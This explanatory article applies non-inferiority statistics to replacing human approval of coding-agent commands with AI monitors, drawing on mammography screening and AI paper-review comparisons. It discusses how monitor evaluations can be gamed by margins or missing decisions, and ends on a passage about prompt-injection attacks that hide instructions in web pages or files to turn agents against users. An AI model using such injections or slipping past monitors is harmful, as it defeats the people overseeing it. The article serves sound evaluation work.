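# Non-inferiority to human reviewers as a test for replacing human oversight with AI

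## The question and the basic measures

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is worse than an established one by more than a set amount. Medical researchers use it to compare treatments. The test has become relevant to review work because organisations are using AI systems to check decisions, images, text and the actions of other AI systems. They often defend the change by claiming that the AI does this at least as well as people did.

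A recent case is coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. They often work inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they can edit certain files but cannot reach the network. To run a command outside the sandbox, an agent needs approval, which used to come from the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave this decision to a second AI agent. Anthropic did much the same with its own coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code used to ask users by default before running commands or modifying files, and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would make these decisions by default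 on several subscription plans. The product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

Suppose the maker of such a monitor reports that it is 90% accurate. An organisation deciding whether to switch can do little with that number. It doesn't measure how users would have done on the same commands. It also combines two kinds of mistake, letting a dangerous command through and stopping a harmless one, which have very different consequences. Even a better-chosen figure may not allow a comparison with users. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer refused 90.3% of one set of synthetic dangerous requests, but they give no matching figure for human users.

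### Sensitivity, false alarms and prevalence

A monitor is an AI system that reviews cases or actions and passes, flags or blocks them in place of a human reviewer. The human comparator is the specific group of reviewers, working under specific conditions, whose results an evaluator compares with the monitor's. A security engineer with time to read each command and a developer on the sixtieth prompt of the day are different comparators, and a monitor could easily perform better than one but worse than the other.

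Four rates describe how a reviewer performs. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags or blocks, and specificity is the remainder. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly bad, so it describes the work rather than the reviewer. Measuring any of these requires a reference standard, which is the evaluator's basis for deciding that a case was truly bad, such as later outcomes or the judgment of an expert panel.

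In this example, 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a prevalence of 0.1%. The counts for the user and the monitor are hypothetical, and the last two rows show rules that involve no judgement.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,990) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 | 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 99.75% |
| Monitor | 9 | 100 | 90% | 1.0% | 98.99% |
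| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.90% |
| Refuse everything | 10 | 9,990 | 100% | 100% | 0.10% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, and by that measure the best policy is to approve everything. The user comes second and the monitor, which stops nearly twice as many dangerous actions as the user, comes third. The reason is visible in the formula:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

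At a prevalence of 0.1%, catching all dangerous actions instead of none raises accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point lowers accuracy by about ten times as much. So when dangerous actions are rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom the reviewer interrupts harmless work. A monitor with 90% accuracy on these 10,000 actions makes 1,000 mistakes. It might have stopped all 10 dangerous actions and 1,000 harmless ones, or missed all 10 and stopped 990 harmless ones.

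Bad cases are probably this rare in ordinary agent traffic. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer refused 7 of 10,000 actions, though a refusal does not prove that an action was dangerous. Test sets usually have a much higher share of bad cases, because measuring sensitivity requires many of them and evaluators usually have to add them. If half of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and both reviewers kept the rates in the table, the monitor's accuracy would be about 94.5% and the user's about 74.9%, reversing their ranking. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate do not change with prevalence in this way, so they are better than accuracy for predicting performance in real use from a test. They can still change if the dangerous cases in the test are easier or harder to spot than the real ones.

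Measured accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of one language model sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. One configuration had an accuracy of 69.6% on all the questions. Its accuracy rose to 79.0% when Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, although its labels stayed the same. Reviewers with nearly equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. The eight configurations had accuracies between 68.2% and 70.3%, but they gave differing labels to 24.3% of the questions.

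Approval rates are also a poor substitute for sensitivity, because they show how many dangers a reviewer missed only when somebody knows which of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and reads this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be right, and the company has some supporting evidence, since the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But the 97% alone cannot establish it, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

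### Better, the same, or no worse by more than a margin

An organisation comparing a monitor with its human reviewers can make one of three claims. Superiority means that the monitor is better. Equivalence means that their performance differs by no more than a stated amount in either direction. Non-inferiority means that the monitor is not worse by more than a margin. The organisation has to set this margin, the largest loss of performance it will accept, before it sees the data.

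Suppose people catch 50% of dangerous actions and the margin is 5 percentage points. A monitor is superior if its true sensitivity is above 50%, equivalent if it is between 45% and 55%, and non-inferior if it is anywhere above 45%. A monitor that catches 90% is superior and non-inferior but not equivalent. One that catches 47% is non-inferior and equivalent, though slightly worse than the people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that researchers once called non-inferiority trials "clinical equivalence trials". The older name was misleading, because the aim is only to show that the new drug is "not materially worse than the control", and a much better drug would also pass.

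Everyday phrasing often blurs these claims. Anthropic set out to test whether its automated check was "as safe or safer than an average user", and concluded that it "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. Outperforming is a superiority claim and needs no margin, but matching is a claim of equivalence or non-inferiority. That claim has no definite meaning without a figure for how large a shortfall would count as failing to match, and the announcement doesn't give one.

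A claim about sensitivity alone would also be too weak. A monitor that refuses every action catches all the dangerous ones, so it passes any non-inferiority test on sensitivity, but it makes the agent useless. The organisation also needs to set a limit on false alarms, or compare the monitor and the human reviewers at the same false alarm rate.

Non-inferiority suits a replacement that is attractive for reasons other than better performance. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) gives the example of online psychological treatment, which is easier to distribute than face-to-face therapy and could be the better choice if its effects are close enough. Automating the approval of agent actions has a similar appeal. According to Anthropic, permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security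 decisions a day, and an agent that has to wait for each answer cannot work alone for long. An organisation might reasonably accept a small loss in sensitivity to get this time back, but it would have no reason to accept any loss from a monitor that was slower or more expensive than human reviewers.

The same kind of no-worse-than standard appears in code review, where engineers read a proposed change before it joins the shared software. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that looks for the minimum human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert removes a change that the team had already accepted. This standard uses later outcomes instead of counting the errors that reviewers catch. A formal test would also need a margin, since no finite number of changes can show that the rise in reverts or incidents is exactly zero.

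Drug researchers adopted the non-inferiority design for an ethical reason. The simplest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, but if an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible injury, withholding it from half the patients is usually unacceptable. Researchers then give those patients the existing treatment and try to show that the new drug is worse by no more than a small amount. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* (Cho, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a trial leaves room to weigh other advantages of the new therapy, such as lower cost or fewer adverse effects. The ethical reason applies only partly to the review of AI agents. An organisation would not want to switch off all checking of agents that can delete a production database just to learn what the checking achieves, but, unlike doctors, it can run that experiment in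 a test environment where nothing real can break.

Whichever claim an organisation makes, its evidence is only a sample of decisions. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true figure, calculated from the sample, and it narrows as the sample grows. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true figure. If a monitor stopped 9 of 10 dangerous actions, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, but if it stopped 900 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 88% to 92%.

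### Whether the monitor is as good, and whether the checking is good enough

A monitor can be non-inferior to people who catch very little. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. A different monitor that stopped 13% would be roughly as good as those testers, but it would let through 87 of every 100 dangerous commands. Non-inferiority measures only how the monitor compares with people, so a monitor can meet that standard even when the checking is very poor in absolute terms.

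Drug regulators have dealt with this gap for decades. The FDA has warned in its regulations since 1985 that similarity between two drugs can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) separates relative efficacy (performance against the existing treatment) from absolute efficacy (performance against no treatment). In drug regulation, a non-inferiority comparison is usually meant to establish absolute efficacy. Earlier placebo trials have measured how much the existing drug helps. If the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than that amount, it must have some effect of its own, even if it is noticeably weaker.

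That inference requires knowing how effective the old method is. Axelsson argues that comparing two experimental therapies, neither with much evidence behind it, would typically do little to advance knowledge. For human review, how hard it is to establish the effect depends on what the evaluator measures. If the measure is how many commands in a known-dangerous set are caught, the no-review baseline (what would happen if nobody checked) is zero. If the measure is an outcome such as incidents, the baseline is much harder to know, because some dangerous commands fail by themselves and engineers repair the effects of others before they do harm. If human review was preventing few incidents, removing it would add few, so almost any replacement will appear to be no worse.

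The EMA draft describes a three-arm trial as the ideal way to answer both questions, with patients randomly assigned to the new treatment, the existing one or a placebo. The equivalent for review would compare the monitor, the human reviewers and no review on the same kind of work. Some medical trials also test doing nothing as the proposed alternative. Of the 94 non-inferiority trials with a placebo that Cho and colleagues examined, 33 started from the hypothesis that the placebo was no worse than the active treatment, and many of these tested whether patients needed antibiotics, or needed them for so long. A positive result in such a trial is evidence against the standard treatment. Similarly, if an organisation found that skipping review was non-inferior to its human approval step, it would learn that the step did little, and a monitor that only matched the step would be of little use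 as a safeguard.

The absolute question also depends on volume. The hypothetical monitor in the table lets through one dangerous action per 10,000 actions, so a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let through about 100 dangerous ones. Replacing people also tends to raise the volume, since nobody has to stop and wait. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, users of the automated check propose about 25% more code changes. If agents take 25% more actions and the prevalence and miss rate stay the same, the number of missed dangerous actions also rises by 25%. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how much harm those actions do, which the rates in the table don't reflect, because they count a lost scratch file and a leaked customer database equally.

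## The statistical test for "no worse than"

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the monitor is not good enough, and the data have to overturn it. Let S_H be the true sensitivity of the human comparator, S_M the true sensitivity of the monitor, and δ the margin. The two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: S_H − S_M ≥ δ. People catch more than the monitor does, by at least the margin.
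- Alternative hypothesis: S_H − S_M < δ. If the monitor falls short at all, it does so by less than the margin.

An ordinary test of difference starts from the assumption that the AI and human reviewers are equally good, and an evaluator who collects little data will usually be unable to reject it. In a non-inferiority test, that evaluator will usually be unable to justify replacing the human reviewers.

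### Reading the interval against the margin

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for S_M − S_H and declare the monitor non-inferior if the lower end is above −δ. The EMA draft puts the risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority under this rule at 2.5%, since a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. The FDA guidance uses control minus test instead, so the upper end of the interval must be below the margin.

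With a margin of 5 percentage points, the possible results look like this:

| 95% interval for monitor minus human (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +2 to +10 | Non-inferior and superior |
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior and equivalent, but not shown to be superior |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, yet statistically worse |
| −8 to +3 | Inconclusive |
| −9 to −2 | Statistically worse, but inconclusive about the margin |
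| −14 to −7 | Worse by more than the margin |

A result can be both non-inferior and statistically worse, and the FDA guidance includes an example. The whole interval is below zero, so the monitor very probably catches less than people do. But the shortfall is unlikely to exceed 4 points, and the organisation decided beforehand to accept anything under 5. Large studies are the most likely to produce this result, because their intervals are narrow enough to fit between the margin and zero. An organisation that gets this result should report both findings, since "non-inferior" alone suggests that nothing was lost.

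An inconclusive result is not evidence that the monitor is inferior. With an interval from −8 to +3, the monitor could be slightly better than people or much worse, and the evaluator needs more data to tell which.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose people stop 16 of 20 dangerous commands and a monitor stops 12 of another 20. The monitor's sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −48 to +8. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes shortfalls of up to about 48 points, so the result does not show that the monitor is as good as the people.

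A small study is more likely than a large one to find no significant difference, so an organisation that treats such a finding as proof of equal performance benefits from testing less. AI researchers sometimes reason this way. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls two question-answering systems comparable because the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. Drug companies may similarly be tempted to claim non-inferiority after a trial fails to show that their product is better. The EMA draft says that regulators will rarely accept a switch at that stage. The company will probably not have fixed a suitable margin beforehand, and it can now see which margins it would pass.

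A comparison between AI and human reviewers of scientific papers shows how much this matters. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that writes five reviews of a paper and merges them into a decision to accept or reject. They tested it against the real decisions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, but took their human figures from another conference, NeurIPS. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Yamada and colleagues left out the 118 withdrawn papers, treated one committee's decisions as correct, and scored the other committee against them.

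They then randomly dropped papers from the larger class until accepted and rejected papers were equally common, and ran an ordinary test of difference. They found no significant difference, either for papers from 2017–2024, which might have been in the model's training data, or for papers from 2025, which could not have been. They concluded that the AI and the human reviewers "achieve comparable accuracy".

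The stated sample sizes are 412 papers for the humans, and 698 and then 876 for the AI. These hold up against the other figures in the paper. The human data contain 206 accepted papers, and twice that is 412. The AI sizes fit sets of about 1,000 papers with acceptance rates of 35% and 44%. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference.

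| Papers judged by the AI | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Verdict at a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | 69.1% | 66.0% | +3.1 | −2.6 to +8.8 | Non-inferior |
| 2025 | 66.0% | 66.3% | −0.3 | −5.8 to +5.2 | Inconclusive |

So two results that look the same under the ordinary test lead to different conclusions once there is a margin. The 5-point margin is only an illustration, as Yamada and colleagues did not set one. The inconclusive result is for the newer papers, which are the better guide to how the reviewer would do on future submissions.

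That second verdict, however, depends on how the interval is calculated. Dropping papers to balance the classes throws away information. If one instead keeps all the papers and averages the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers, the 2025 interval becomes roughly −4.6 to +4.7, and the AI passes. The EMA draft asks companies to specify in advance how they will calculate their intervals. Otherwise, when a result is this close to the margin, an evaluator could pick the method that gives the verdict they want.

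### When both reviewers judge the same cases

In that comparison, the AI and the human committees judged different papers, from different conferences. An evaluator with a set of known bad cases can instead use a paired design, in which both reviewers judge every case. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example, the VISIT STROKE study. Neurologists do two ward rounds for each stroke patient on the same day, one in person and one by video, and the study tests whether the assessments made by video are correct nearly as often as those made in person.

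Suppose people and a monitor both review the same 600 dangerous commands, with these hypothetical results:

| | People catch it | People miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor catches it** | a = 420 | b = 57 |
| **Monitor misses it** | c = 63 | d = 60 |

The monitor's sensitivity is (a + b)/n, or 79.5%, and the people's is (a + c)/n, or 80.5%. Subtracting one from the other removes a:

S_M − S_H = (b − c)/n = −6/600 = −1 percentage point

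The difference depends only on the discordant cases, those that one reviewer caught and the other missed. To find its variance, give each case a score of +1 if only the monitor caught it, −1 if only the people did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (b − c)/n, the difference in sensitivity. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, because every discordant case contributes 1. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the difference:

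variance = [b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n²

Here that gives a standard error of 1.83 points and a 95% interval from −4.6 to +2.6, so the monitor passes at a 5-point margin. If the same two sensitivities had come from two separate sets of 600 commands, the interval would have run from −5.5 to +3.5, making the result inconclusive. Pairing helps because some commands are harder than others for everyone. With separate sets, one reviewer may happen to get more of the hard ones, which adds noise to the comparison.

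#### Small samples

The simple formula can fail badly when there are few cases. If the human reviewers and the monitor catch the same 18 of 20 dangerous commands and miss the other two, then b and c are zero, and so is the variance. The interval therefore has zero width, and the monitor passes at any margin, however small.

The statistician Toshiro Tango proposed an interval that avoids this. For each possible value θ of the true difference, it calculates the variance that one would expect if θ were correct. The formula appears in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. The interval contains every θ for which

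|b − c − nθ| ≤ 1.96 × √(n[2q + θ(1 − θ)])

where q is the most likely share of cases that only the people catch, given θ. For the 20 commands this gives an interval of about −16 to +16 points, a much more sensible reflection of what 20 cases can show. For the 600 commands it gives −4.6 to +2.6, the same as the simple formula. Hengelbrock and colleagues explain that Tango's interval agrees with a non-inferiority test by Jun-mo Nam that many researchers use for planning paired studies. With a margin of zero, Nam's test becomes McNemar's test, the usual way to look for a difference between paired proportions.

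Robert Newcombe's intervals, another option, combine separate intervals for the two sensitivities. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended his own interval for large differences and two of Newcombe's for small ones. No approximate method is fully reliable. In one example in that paper, Tango's interval could contain the true difference as little as 84% of the time. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, found that with 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients, an approximate test with a nominal error rate of 5% had an actual rate of 12.9%. Exact methods, which add up the probabilities of all possible tables, kept the rate below 5%. For two separate groups, *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority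 Confirmatory Trials* (2022) compares the simple interval with several alternatives, including another of Newcombe's.

#### Cases that come in clusters

All these formulas treat the cases as independent, but dangerous commands from one agent session often resemble each other, and one tired tester may miss ten in a row. The 600 commands then carry less information than 600 unrelated ones. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores within a cluster. If the 600 commands came from 60 sessions of 10 commands each and ρ were 0.1, the variance would nearly double. The interval would widen to about −5.9 to +3.9, and the monitor would no longer pass.

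A more direct method adds up the scores within each cluster and calculates the variance from how much those totals differ. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used Nancy Obuchowski's variance estimate, which is of this general kind, because the same pairs of radiologists had read many of the mammograms. In the review of agent actions, the cluster might be the session, the human tester or the type of attack. If an evaluator writes 30 variants of each of 20 attacks, the number of independent cases may be closer to 20 than to 600.

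### How many bad cases the test needs

A monitor that is exactly as good as people can still fail the test by bad luck. Researchers usually plan for at least an 80% chance of passing if the two are truly equal. The lower end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference, and in one study out of five the observed difference will itself be more than 0.84 standard errors below zero. So the margin has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. In a paired design with equal sensitivities, the standard error is √(ψ/n), where ψ is the share of bad cases that are discordant. Solving for n gives

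n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ/δ²

With a 5-point margin and 20% discordance, the test needs about 627 bad cases. Discordance is hard to know before the study, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. If both reviewers catch 80% of bad cases, discordance is zero when they miss the same cases and 32% when their mistakes are independent, which the paper treats as the upper limit.

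| Discordant share | 2-point margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 314 | 78 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 627 | 157 |
| 32% | 6,272 | 1,004 | 251 |

If two reviewers with 80% sensitivity each judge a separate group of cases, a 5-point margin requires about 1,004 bad cases per group, or 2,008 in total. Pairing halves that total even when the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and cuts it by more than two thirds at 20% discordance. The margin matters even more, since halving it quadruples the number of cases. All of these cases must be truly bad, so at a prevalence of 0.1% an evaluator would have to go through about 627,000 ordinary actions to find the 627 needed at 20% discordance.

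A study can be far smaller if its planners expect the new method to be much better. *Study of Bladder Cancer Detection in Standard White Light Versus AI-Supported Endoscopy-02* reports a non-inferiority trial with a 5-point margin that planned for only 32 patients per group. Its planners assumed a sensitivity of 90% with AI and 71% without it. That put the expected result 24 points above the lowest acceptable difference, instead of the 5 points expected if the methods were equally sensitive. The figure of 32 also seems to allow a 5% risk of a false pass. At the usual 2.5%, the same assumptions give about 41 patients per group. If both methods had a sensitivity of 71%, the trial would have needed about 1,290 patients with cancer in each group. With 32, the confidence interval would have extended about 22 points either side of the observed difference.

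Small trials like this are reasonable if the expected advantage is real. But in effect they test whether the new method is much better, and they provide very little evidence about one that is only about as good. A team that hopes its monitor will match people, rather than far outperform them, therefore needs a larger study.

### A randomised example: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is one of the largest non-inferiority trials of AI in review work. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

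The AI sorted the examinations by risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The trial supports replacing the second reader for many women and giving radiologists AI help. It did not test screening without a radiologist, because at least one read every examination.

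The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The margin was relative. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it had to stay below 1.20, which corresponds to a 20% increase.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
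| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. It was not superior on this outcome, because the interval includes 1. Gommers and colleagues give a p-value of 0.41, which appears to come from a test of whether the rates differ at all. The one-sided p-value for whether the ratio is below 1.20 is about 0.02.

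The trial passed only narrowly despite its size. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872 women after exclusions, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. A standard approximation based on these counts reproduces the published interval. By that approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above 1.20. The trial could pass at this size only because the AI group had a somewhat lower rate. If the observed rates had been equal, the interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35 and the result would have been inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates were equal, the trial would have needed about 470 interval cancers in each group, or roughly 270,000 women per group.

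The other results make the conclusion more convincing than this narrow pass suggests. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support across age groups and breast densities, although not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 against 48). Sensitivity could rise significantly without a significant fall in the interval cancer rate because it also rises when screening finds more cancers. Judging by the published figures, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 260 in the other. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from these extra detections rather than from the drop in missed cancers, which was only about 11.

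### Passing on both kinds of error

A monitor can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, so it has to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity. Shan and colleagues write this as a compound hypothesis. The null is that the new test is worse by at least the margin on either measure, and the alternative is that it is within the margin on both. Each measure has its own margin. A 5-point margin may be reasonable for sensitivity, but for specificity it would let a monitor stop about 500 more of every 10,000 harmless actions than people do.

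Since the monitor must pass both tests, the evaluator can run each at the usual 2.5% error rate without correction. A monitor that is truly inferior on sensitivity has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and adding a second requirement cannot raise its chance of passing overall. However, requiring both passes calls for a larger sample. If an acceptable monitor has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising each chance to 90% gives it an 81% chance of passing both, but increases the number of bad cases needed in the earlier example from about 627 to about 840.

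Shan and colleagues chose a different rule, which evaluators should avoid. They set the product of the two tests' error rates to 5%, so each test can have an error rate of about 22%. The overall error rate is then 5% for a monitor exactly at both margins, but a monitor that is inferior on sensitivity and hardly ever raises a false alarm would pass about 22% of the time. Their example compares two scans for throat cancer in 11 patients with the disease and 25 without it. With two of their methods, they find the scans non-inferior to within one percentage point on both measures. But each scan caught three tumours that the other missed, so the simple 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about −44 to +44 points, which is too wide to rule out a one-point difference.

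The comparison between AI and human paper reviewers also looks very different when the two kinds of error are separate. If the bad cases are papers that should be rejected, the figures that Yamada and colleagues report are:

| Reviewer | Papers correctly rejected (sensitivity) | Good papers wrongly rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees | 83% | 52% |
| AI, papers from 2017–2024 | 55% | 17% |
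| AI, papers from 2025 | 48% | 17% |

The AI catches a smaller share of the papers that should be rejected than the committees do, by 28 to 35 percentage points. Even with the widest error margins in the paper, that gap far exceeds a 5-point non-inferiority margin. But the AI also wrongly rejects far fewer good papers, so its average accuracy is close to the committees'. A conference that used it as a filter would let in about half of the papers it meant to keep out.

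The balance between the two errors depends partly on the model's instructions. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if it was unsure, the share of bad papers it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, close to the committees' 17%. The share of good papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%, still below the committees' 52%. Average accuracy barely changed, and they kept the original instructions. The stricter version would have been the better candidate for a filter. However, the error margins on these figures are about 8 to 10 points, too wide to establish non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points.

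They also report that the AI did significantly better than the committees on the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers accepted with the share of accepted papers that were good. This is weak evidence of better reviewing, because F1 rises with the proportion of good papers in the set, and that proportion was higher in the ICLR sets. A reviewer that accepted every paper would have scored about 0.52 on the older papers and 0.61 on the newer ones, while the committees scored 0.49.

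MASAI does well by this standard. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come from calling back more healthy women. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, also found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

### How poor conduct makes reviewers look alike

Careless work usually hurts researchers who aim to show a difference, because noise hides the effect they are looking for, but noise can help researchers who aim to show non-inferiority. The FDA guidance warns that sloppy design and conduct create a bias towards finding non-inferiority, and it lists poor measurement, patients who do not follow their assigned treatment and patients who drop out among the causes.

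Suppose people catch 80% of dangerous commands and a monitor catches 70%. An organisation compares them in live use, but the staff in the monitor group get nervous and decide 60% of the dangerous cases themselves. The monitor group's sensitivity is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 80% = 76%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, and a large enough study would show the monitor to be non-inferior at a 5-point margin. Mislabelled cases also shrink the gap. If 30% of the supposedly dangerous commands are really harmless and both reviewers rightly let them through, the measured sensitivities fall to 56% and 49%, which are only 7 points apart.

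Changing the analysis afterwards cannot fully repair this. The usual safeguard in medical trials is to analyse all patients in their assigned groups, whatever treatment they received. The FDA points out that this is cautious in a superiority trial but not necessarily in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who switch treatments make the groups more alike. Leaving those patients out creates other biases. In its draft, the EMA advises against doing so by default and prefers trials that prevent such problems.

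Both regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. A test of blatantly dangerous commands has little assay sensitivity, since almost any reviewer would catch them all. An evaluator can check a test's sensitivity by running a deliberately weakened monitor through it. If the weakened monitor also passes as non-inferior, the test is too easy or too noisy to support any conclusion about the real monitor.

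Missing decisions are a particular risk with automated reviewers, which can time out or return an answer that the software cannot read. Suppose the paired test above began with 630 dangerous commands, and the evaluator left out 30 on which the monitor gave no decision. The remaining 600 give the interval of −4.6 to +2.6, which passes. If the live system lets a command run when the monitor does not answer, the 30 omitted commands should count as misses. If people caught 24 of them, c rises from 63 to 87, the difference becomes −4.8 points, and the interval runs from −8.5 to −1.0. The monitor is now statistically worse than people, and the test no longer supports replacing them.

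Hengelbrock and colleagues propose a method that uses pairs with one missing result, and in their simulations it gives narrower intervals than dropping those pairs. The method assumes that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what the result would have been. That is doubtful for a monitor that times out mostly on long or obfuscated commands, which may also be the ones it is most likely to get wrong. For an automated reviewer, it is safer to score a missing decision by what the live system would do without one. A missing decision on a harmful command then counts as a miss if the command would run and as a catch if the system would block it. Harmless commands need the same treatment, because a system that blocks whenever the monitor times out will also raise more false alarms.

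## Choosing the margin

The examples so far have mostly used a margin of 5 percentage points, but there is no statistical reason why it must be 5, and a wide enough margin would let almost any monitor pass. In its 2005 guideline, which the 2025 draft is due to replace, the European Medicines Agency required both clinical and statistical grounds for the choice of margin and said that no rule could cover every clinical situation. Drug regulators still have a standard method, and parts of it apply to review work.

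### How drug regulators set a margin

Regulators first estimate the benefit of the existing treatment over no treatment, which the FDA calls M1. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 might have no effect, so the margin can never be larger than M1. Regulators then set the trial's margin at M2, the largest loss of benefit that would be acceptable in practice. M2 is usually smaller than M1.

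In one of the FDA's examples, 40% of patients recover with the existing drug and 30% with a placebo, so M1 is 10 percentage points. If the new drug has to keep at least half of that benefit, M2 is 5 points.

M1 is estimated from earlier trials, and the estimate is uncertain, so regulators usually take the lower end of its confidence interval. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in pooled placebo trials, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A competing drug, reteplase, met that margin, and the FDA approved it.

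Trials of heart drugs customarily require a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's benefit, partly because a stricter requirement would make the trials impractically large. Antibiotics usually have much bigger effects, and their margins are commonly 10 to 15 percentage points. The EMA draft warns against setting the margin only as a fraction of the old drug's benefit, because a new drug that keeps part of that benefit has some effect but may still lose more than is acceptable for patients.

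Human review illustrates the EMA's objection. If people catch 80% of dangerous commands and the no-review baseline is zero, M1 is 80 points. Preserving half of M1 would allow a monitor that catches barely 40% to replace the human reviewers. M1 excludes monitors that are no better than no review, but the organisation still has to decide how many extra misses it can accept.

### Measuring the benefit of review

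When the measure is harm rather than problems caught, estimating M1 requires a test without review. Organisations seldom run one, but Anthropic published an example. It hired Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or files to make an agent act against its user. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with and without an automated monitor.

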